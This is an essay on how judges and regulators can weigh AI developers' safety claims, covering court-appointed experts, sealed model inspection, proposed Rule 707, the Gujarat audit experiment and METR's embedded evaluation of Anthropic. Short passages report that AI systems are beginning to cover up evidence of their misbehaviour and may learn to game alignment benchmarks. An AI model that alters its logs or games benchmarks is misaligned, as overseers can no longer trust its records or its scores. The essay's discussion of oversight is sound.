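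Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a survey of federal trial judges for a 1993 study by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, only about 20% of those who replied had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so only once. Many preferred to leave the evidence to the parties. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always matched the expert's advice. That may be because the advice was good. But a judge who can't evaluate the parties' experts can't easily evaluate a court-appointed one either, and may defer to that expert because they seem neutral.

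Neutral experts are also hard to find. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of suits over silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four scientists. They reported two years later that the evidence did not link the implants to immune system diseases. The plaintiffs then learned that one panelist, while serving, had taken money for other work from Bristol-Myers Squibb, a defendant. Pointer let the report stand. An Institute of Medicine committee reached a similar conclusion in 1999, so the payment probably didn't affect the result, but it gave the plaintiffs a reason to distrust the report.

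### Special masters and technical committees

A special master takes over part of the judge's work. In the hospital's case, a master with a computing background could supervise the inspection of the model and rule on which test records the developer must produce, so the judge would not have to settle dozens of technical disputes.

Judges can't hand a case to someone else just because it is difficult. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit removed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in the government's case against Microsoft, because the trial judge had given him the central issues to work out. If the judge in the hospital's case asked a master to decide whether the test was sound, an appeals court could undo that appointment too.

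Special masters must meet stricter conflict rules than appointed experts. Unless the parties consent, a master can't have a tie that would disqualify a judge, such as owning even a single share in a party. Rule 706, which governs appointed experts, has no equivalent ban, although a judge can ask about an expert's finances.

Technical committees usually start work after a case ends, checking that a company obeys the judgment. Under Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement, three software experts had access to its source code. Microsoft chose one, the government chose another, and those two picked the third. Nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court, which probably made Microsoft's engineers more open but meant the government had to prove any violation with other evidence. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered a technical committee to help enforce his judgment against Google over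 its search monopoly. If the hospital won an order for better testing, a similar committee could check the developer's future tests. A judge who granted Arkansas's request for outside monitors at OpenAI would need something similar.

### Tutorials and joint questioning

In a tutorial, the parties teach the judge the basics of the field before they argue the case. For one in 2018, Judge William Alsup asked oil companies and two California cities eight questions about climate science. Chevron's lawyer accepted the main conclusions of the United Nations' climate panel, and Alsup told the other companies, which had kept quiet, to say whether they disagreed. The session narrowed the scientific dispute, though he later dismissed the suit on legal grounds.

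A tutorial could teach the hospital's judge why instructions and time affect a model's score, but not how much they affected the score in this case. Each side also chooses its own teachers, and what they say is not normally evidence.

Judges in Australia often question opposing experts together, after the experts have written a joint statement of what they agree on. American judges can do this in a hearing without a jury, but few do. The experts in the hospital's case might agree that more attempts per task would have raised the score and disagree only about how much. The developer's expert might admit under direct questioning that the testers gave the model one attempt at each task. But he has worked with the model and the hospital's expert hasn't, so he could also dismiss her doubts with details that she can't check.

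### Testing the model under seal

The developer will probably say that the model is a trade secret. Baker and Hobart are skeptical of companies that give this reason for refusing to show their systems even to a court, since judges have clear authority to limit who sees the information. They think a party that relies on an AI system's output should generally have to disclose the important information about the system, under a protective order if necessary, or lose the evidence. This rule would cover the developer's test results, which are output from its model.

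Patent courts routinely have the opponent's expert read source code in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, and let the expert print only a few pages. The hospital's expert could similarly run the old model on the developer's machines without holding a copy. The judge could also inspect the material alone, in camera, but a judge who can't interpret a capability test will learn little from looking at billions of weights.

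A party that has to examine evidence on its opponent's computers can lose work. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's team searched training data on computers OpenAI had set up for the purpose. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased search results from one of those computers, and the team had to redo a lot of work. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

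An inspection could settle most of the hospital's technical dispute if the developer still has the old model and the software it ran with, but inspecting the updated version would settle very little. If the new version completed 20 of the tasks, the developer would say the update had made it more capable. If it completed two, the hospital would say the developer had fixed the problem after the attack. Baker and Hobart foresee the difficulty of assessing a system as it was on a given date when it keeps changing.

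### When the old model is gone

If the developer has deleted the old model, the hospital will ask for an adverse inference, an instruction that lets the jury assume the missing evidence would have hurt the developer. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37 allows this for electronic evidence only if the developer deleted it to keep the hospital from using it. If the developer was careless, the judge can impose only milder measures, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. Developers routinely retire models, and there is normally no penalty if the developer deleted the model before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

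The judge has more power over a developer that still has the model and defies an order to let the hospital test it. Under the same rule, the judge can treat a disputed claim as proved, such as the claim that competent testers would have found the model's ability. The hospital might then win without anyone learning whether the test was sound.

The hospital's lawyers should therefore ask for a preservation order on the first day. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the *Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, over OpenAI's objection that this harmed users' privacy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights would help, but a test result also depends on the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model, and a developer may not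 keep all of those.

### When the judge has only an agency's file

Suppose instead that an official had approved the model and the hospital sued the agency. The judge would normally be limited to the agency's record and so couldn't use most of these tools, which depend on new evidence.

| Tool | Who pays in an ordinary lawsuit | Use when the court has only an agency's record |
|---|---|---|
| Screening under Rule 702 | Each side pays its own experts | Rare, because the parties seldom call experts |
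| Court-appointed expert | The parties, in shares the judge sets | Rare, and limited to explaining the record |
| Special master | One or more parties, as the judge decides | Very rare |
| Technical committee | Usually the company under the judgment | Very rare |
| Tutorial | Each side pays for its own presentation | Possible, if it adds no new evidence |
| Joint questioning | Each side pays its own experts | Very rare |
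| Sealed inspection | The side inspecting pays its experts; the judge can divide other costs | The judge can read sealed parts of the record but seldom orders new tests |
| Adverse inference | The party at fault may owe legal fees | Rare; the judge usually orders the agency to complete the record or decide again |

Agencies don't usually have to apply Rule 702 in their own proceedings either. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert at a Social Security hearing estimated how many jobs were available that a former construction worker could still do. She relied partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were in confidential client files. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence, although her refusal could be held against her.

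An agency will cite *Biestek* if it approves a model based on tests whose details the developer keeps secret. The comparison is imperfect because the developer, unlike the Social Security expert, has a large stake in the outcome. But the case suggests that an official who wants the developer's data should demand it before deciding, because a judge may not demand it later.

### How well do judges understand the science?

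*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), the best-known study, surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only about 5% clearly understood falsifiability (the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof), and 4% clearly understood error rates. Both concepts matter in the hospital's case. The claim that the model can't break into networks is open to disproof only if the developer said in advance what score would show that it can.

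Some judges may have understood more than they could explain over the telephone, but an experiment from about the same time points to a similar problem. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) had 144 Florida judges read about a psychology study that one side wanted to use in court. Some versions of the study had serious flaws, such as a missing control group, but the flaws made no detectable difference to whether the judges would admit it.

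Judges became stricter about expert testimony after *Daubert*. In Federal Judicial Center surveys, 75% of judges said in 1991 that they had admitted all the expert testimony in their latest civil trial without limits, compared with 59% in 1998. Jurs, in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, recounts other research that found standards had tightened and that this encouraged lawyers to challenge more experts. Neither result shows that judges were excluding the right experts.

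More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from a research center on forensic statistics, reports that judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. None of the judges reported more than a week of training in forensic science. According to CSAFE (2025), the 164 judges in the sample had taken part in programs at the National Judicial College, so they may have been keener on training than most. Forensic science is also easier than AI in one respect, because the same methods come up in case after case.

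A judge who knows what to ask can expose a bad answer without knowing much science. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked an expert for his method's error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction. A developer would make much the same mistake if it claimed that having had no catastrophe proves its tests work.

Some judges may turn to AI for help. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey to which 112 of 502 sampled federal judges responded. If the hospital's judge asked a chatbot to explain the expert reports, the chatbot might be the defendant's product, and the hospital's lawyers might never find out.

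### A new manual and a stalled rule

Baker and Hobart's guide to AI appears in Kagan, Kaye and colleagues (2025), *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*, which the Federal Judicial Center produces with the National Academies and sends to federal judges. This is the first edition to include a guide to AI. Most of the guide's examples concern AI output that a party offers as evidence, such as a facial recognition match, rather than a developer's tests of its own model. Baker and Hobart knew of no court that had yet applied the *Daubert* factors to AI, and they don't expect one leading case to settle the matter, because each system differs. They mainly advise judges to ask careful questions and put the answers on the record.

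Even neutral guidance can become political. In February 2026, the Center withdrew the manual's new chapter on climate science after Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased. A chapter telling judges how to assess AI developers' tests could attract similar complaints.

The judiciary has also considered a new rule of evidence for AI. The 2025 draft of Rule 707, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply the tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Furman reports that most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and that commenters disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for such evidence. The committee's revised draft covers only AI and requires an expert except in unusual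 cases where other proof, such as convincing validation tests, is good enough.

In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 yet, and in June the body above it sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

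Rule 707 would not apply to the developer's expert in the hospital's case, because he is testifying in person. It could apply if the developer had used another model to grade the 50 break-ins and offered the scores through an employee who didn't know how the grader worked. The draft's explanatory note is more useful for safety claims. Under the note, judges would consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated a system, whether the opponent has access to it, and whether someone could reproduce its output. A judge can already ask all of this under Rule 702, and the hospital's lawyers should suggest that the judge do so.

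### Would a specialist court do better?

Congress could send disputes over AI safety claims to a specialist court, as it sends patent appeals to the Federal Circuit and vaccine injury claims to a group of special masters. At a 2025 workshop of the National Academies, the law professor Thomas Merrill doubted that courts are equipped to make all the critical technical decisions that agencies now make. Paul Ray, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, was more optimistic, saying that courts already separate scientific questions from legal ones in private lawsuits and can do the same in cases involving agencies.

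A specialist judge who had seen 20 capability tests would know to ask how many attempts the model got. She could also notice when a developer defended a method that it had criticized in an earlier case. A generalist judge may see only one such test in a career. But an AI court might hear only a handful of safety cases a year, whereas the special masters who decide US vaccine-injury claims have heard thousands, many about the same few injuries. Its judges' knowledge of testing would also go out of date quickly.

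Staffing an AI court would be harder still. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, have been paid by one as independent evaluators, or may want to work for one later. Former employees may still own shares. Europe's Unified Patent Court has a similar problem, because many of its part-time technical judges also work as patent attorneys. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer might leave an AI court with academics who have never tested a frontier model before its release.

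A ban that covered only people with ties to the defendant would be easier to satisfy but would miss a subtler bias. Someone who used to work for a rival might be hard on the defendant's unusual mistakes but easy on a shortcut that every developer takes, because it would seem normal to her. If the whole industry gives its models too little time on tests, a court of former insiders might accept the practice in every case, whereas a biased expert in an ordinary court usually affects only one. Developers would also have a strong interest in who got appointed.

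A generalist judge can do well when the technical facts are undisputed, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The judge in the hospital case would need help because the two experts disagree. For now, a generalist judge with a temporary panel seems better than a permanent court. Each side could name one member, as in the Microsoft settlement, and those two could choose the third. All three would disclose their past employers and shareholdings. The judge could let the panel run the old model and ask them only what the model could do with better instructions. The jury would then decide whether the developer should have found that out before release.

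## Which documents should earn weight, and how much

A judge can sometimes have a neutral panel run a model again, but officials usually have to work from documents, most of which come from the developer. An official can give a document one of four levels of weight:

- none, if she would decide the same way without it;
- a lead, if it tells her what to check but gives her no reason to believe the claim;
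- a tiebreaker, if she lets it settle a question that her own checks leave close;
- a presumption, if she accepts a finding she hasn't checked unless someone gives her a specific reason to doubt it.

Regulators and courts defer to a document only when they use it as a tiebreaker or presume that its claims are true. No current document about a frontier model deserves more than a presumption, because the methods for testing these models are too new.

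### Rating the documents

The table gives rough judgments of typical American documents as of late 2026. "Data" means how much of the underlying evidence a reader can get, and "challenge" means how easily someone who knows the subject could find and point out a mistake.

| Document | Thoroughness | Data | Bad results disclosed | Independent checker | Challenge | Penalty if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
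| Marketing statement | Low | None | Hardly any | None | Low | Medium |
| Safety framework | Medium | None | Few | Low | Medium | Medium |
| System card | Medium | Low | Some | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Safety case | High | Medium | Some | Low | High | Medium |
| Raw test logs | Low | High | All, if complete | None | High, for those with access | Medium |
| Independent evaluator's report | High | Medium | Most, unless redacted | Medium | Medium | Low |
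| Incident history | Medium | Low | Many | Low | Medium | Medium |

An official shouldn't add up the ratings. An otherwise excellent safety case that omits a failed test can do more harm than an advertisement, because people are more likely to believe it.

A safety framework is mostly a set of promises by the company, often softened by phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Officials can check the company's conduct against it, but it provides little evidence about what a particular model can do.

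Raw logs rate low on thoroughness because they contain no argument, yet they may be the most useful thing a developer can hand over. An official who can read them has less need to defer to anyone, but she needs to know that they are complete and that the model couldn't alter them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and it wanted developers to protect their monitoring tools as they would any security-critical system. Sharing logs also creates a target for attackers. METR had two security incidents this year, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

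A serious incident can refute a safety claim, but a clean incident history is much weaker evidence for one, because it may only mean that nobody was looking for incidents. The Next Web reported that the system on Anthropic's contractor platforms wasn't recording flagged conversations, so its log would have looked clean however people used the models.

The penalty for a false statement depends partly on who receives it. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison, whereas the same statement on a website might lead only to a civil suit. A federal agency can therefore make a system card somewhat more trustworthy by having an executive sign it and submit it to the agency.

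### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to make outside auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report differently if the plants no longer chose and paid them.

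The existing system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports. But a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of only about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

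The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them into a reformed system for two years, with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant its auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings;
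- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were over the limit, while engineers who rechecked found that 59% were. The reform made false reports about 80% less likely. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

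Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the reformed plants. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often a clean report was true, assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Under the old system, about 56% of readings were actually within the limit and auditors reported about 84% as within it, so a clean report was true about 66% of the time (55.7/84.5). An official who ignored the reports and assumed every reading was clean would have been right 56% of the time, so she learned very little from the audits. Under the reform, a clean report was true about 92% of the time (61.5/66.9).

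### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to other industries. They also couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants got them all together. They did have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

Two honest teams can disagree about whether an AI model could help make a weapon, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney's emissions a few days apart should get similar readings. Rechecks of AI evaluations would therefore work best for automated tests. If an evaluator had skewed five results and an official reran each test with a probability of 20%, the official would have about a 67% chance of rerunning at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵).

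Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model well, and several of them already work with more than one developer.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish the plants. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to nearly 10% of them at least once. American officials have no comparable routine power over AI models, so more honest reports might not lead developers to reduce risk the way they led the plants to reduce pollution.

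The experiment is still a warning about Illinois's audits, because an auditor that wants the developer to rehire it has a reason to be lenient even if its fee can't depend on the result.

### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to Neely's (2026) summary of the terms in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Clubic). Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

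Some companies used to require METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* improved on those terms by giving companies no right to approve the report. But any of them could withdraw without METR telling the public, so readers of such a report can't know whether a company with bad results has dropped out.

On November 5, METR published its largest assessment of Anthropic so far. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people had worked at the company for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between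 March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

The public can't check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

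Neely describes a narrower power in the October terms, which let Anthropic require redactions only in categories set in advance. METR's assessment began two months before Anthropic announced those terms, which may explain the difference.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. It also had other funding, having raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August. This removes the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator and controlled METR's access, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

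METR disclosed two other problems. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Officials should ask Anthropic for the missing figures. One member of the METR team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR handled this conflict fairly well, because a colleague without it reviewed the member's work.

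METR's record suggests that its judgment is independent, even if it depends on developers for access. Its agreement with Anthropic means more because it sometimes disagrees. In the spring it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion on automated research. It agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). It was more positive about the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it read without redactions, and found the evidence "generally clearly represented" (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)).

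None of these METR reviews could support a claim about biological weapons, because METR did not test for that risk. According to Neely, SecureBio is reviewing the biosecurity chapter of Anthropic's risk reports.

OpenAI has not gone as far. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised evaluators in September.

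A regulator need not accept the public version of any of these reports. If she has read the redacted pages, the redactions should not reduce the weight she gives the report.

### How much weight, and what cancels it

The next table gives the most weight that a good version of each document could support, and the main ways to lose it.

| Document | Most weight | What would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
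| Marketing statement | None | There is nothing to cancel, but the company can be held to its words |
| Safety framework | A lead on how the company should have acted | A threshold loosened, or an exception made, without notice |
| System card | A lead on the model's abilities; a tiebreaker where rechecks of similar results have matched | A changed model, or an unreported test |
| Safety case | A tiebreaker | A false assumption that the argument needs, or a known bad result left out |
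| Raw test logs | Strong evidence, with little need for deference | Missing runs, or logs that the model could edit |
| Independent evaluator's report | A presumption on what the evaluator tested itself | A changed model, hidden redactions, or developer control of the findings |
| Incident history | Strong evidence of danger, a lead at most on safety | Broken logging, or serious incidents that outsiders found first |

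The most common problem is that the model has changed since it was assessed. METR's November review of automated research covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, so its conclusions were almost four months old when it appeared. When a model changes, an official should set aside only the claims that the change could affect. New training puts every claim about the model's abilities in doubt, but it doesn't affect a finding that thieves can't reach the company's servers.

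If the developer knew about a bad result and left it out, the official should stop deferring to any part of the document. She was relying on the developer to tell her what she couldn't find out herself, and it has shown that it won't. Boeing made this kind of omission when it didn't report the ten-second simulator test.

Officials should withdraw less weight for an honest mistake than for deception. For example, Anthropic itself disclosed a gap in its classifier coverage involving contractors. Officials should stop giving weight to its claim that the classifiers ran everywhere, and they have good reason to check its other claims about where its safeguards run. But if they withdrew all weight whenever a developer admitted an error, developers would admit fewer errors.

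### Should a company's own paperwork count at all?

Some people would give no weight to anything a company writes about its own safety. The old audits in Gujarat support them. Factories made those reports almost useless just by influencing the auditors, and a developer has more control than that because it writes its own system card. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or refute, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean that training taught the models to game them. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that the field can work out what the standards should be.

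Regulators and courts should probably give no weight to bare reassurance, but they should give some to admissions. A developer usually has no reason to lie when it reports that its safeguards failed. An admission that a model is dangerously good at hacking is less reliable, because it also promotes the model's abilities. Officials who ignored everything a company writes would also lose their best guide to what to test.

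Others would reward good documentation with lighter review to give companies a reason to invest in it. A developer may not record a problem if it expects doing so to bring only trouble. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough risk management records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get.

Officials risk rewarding paperwork for its length. Kierans and colleagues also describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. The Gujarat bonus paid auditors for accuracy, which suggests a better basis for reward. An official might rerun half of a new developer's tests, then cut that to a fifth once the results had matched for a year or two. She should always rerun some tests, and she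 should use the lighter review only for the kinds of claim she has been able to check.

A third group thinks that only government testers can justify trust. SE Gyges (2026) comes close to this view in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those people. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

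The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove them.

Government testing also has problems. Gujarat's High Court created the private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. An American agency would struggle to hire people who can test frontier models, and its leaders might want a particular result, as the Pentagon's hurried assessment of Anthropic shows. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)), and a government agency won't necessarily have either.

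The nonprofit Fathom supports a compromise, the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed private evaluators. The Gujarat results suggest going further and having the government assign the evaluator, pay it from a fund that developers finance, and recheck a sample of its work. The government would need fewer experts than if it tested every model itself, but it would still need enough to do the rechecks.

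### One biological claim with three files

Suppose a statute bars models that give "meaningful help" with biological weapons and makes the developer prove that its model doesn't. The developer claims that the model gives no such help to people with basic training in biology. The same claim could arrive with any of three files:

- **File A** is a system card. The developer reports a trial that found "no statistically significant difference" between people who used the model and people who had only the internet. It gives no numbers.
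- **File B** adds a safety case and complete logs. Each group had 20 people, who attempted a harmless stand-in for one stage of making a weapon. Three model users and two of the others succeeded. The developer also discloses an earlier pilot, on an easier task, in which model users did much better.
- **File C** adds a report by an evaluator that the agency chose and paid. The evaluator tested the release version with 200 people in each group, and 24 model users and 21 of the others succeeded. Agency staff regraded a random fifth of the attempts and got similar results. The official has read the passages that the public can't see.

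Suppose the official starts out thinking the claim is 40% likely to be true. A developer with a true claim could always produce any of these files. A developer with a false claim could produce a file like A 80% of the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. If f is the rate for a false claim, the chance that the claim is true after she reads the file is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × f), which is 45% for A, 63% for B and 87% for C. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI, but the example shows that a file is much stronger evidence when a developer with a false claim could rarely have produced it.

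With File A, the official should treat the card as a lead and ask for the numbers. If the developer won't supply them, she should refuse approval, and a reviewing court should uphold the refusal because the developer had the burden of proof. The court should defer much less to an approval. If her only explanation is that the developer knows its model best, she has given no reason to believe the claim. In an injury suit, the hearsay rule would usually stop the developer from using its own card to prove the card's claims, though the injured person could use the card against it.

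File B lets her judge the trial for herself, and it is too small. If the model had doubled people's success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial this size would have missed the difference more than nine times in ten. The safety case could still serve as a tiebreaker if the statute requires only that the claim be more likely true than not. She could reasonably approve the model on that basis, or refuse it because of the pilot. A reviewing court should accept either decision if she addresses both the pilot and the trial's size, and send it back if she ignores them. In an injury suit, both sides' experts could use the logs, and the pilot would probably be the plaintiff's best exhibit.

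File C earns a presumption in its favor. The difference between the groups is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +8, so the model probably doesn't double people's chances, though it may help a little. The official can approve the model if she explains why a gain that small is acceptable. A court should defer to her view of how well the evaluator ran the trial, because she had the work rechecked. The court should decide for itself whether "meaningful help" could include a gain of a few points, unless Congress left that question to the agency. In an injury suit, the report would be strong evidence that the developer took care, but it would not end the case unless Congress had made approval a bar to such claims.

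File C can still lose its weight. If the developer retrains the model a month later, the official needs new tests before she can presume anything about the new version's abilities. If she learns that the developer knew of a way around the model's refusals and kept it from the evaluator, she should reopen the approval, even though the evaluator did nothing wrong.
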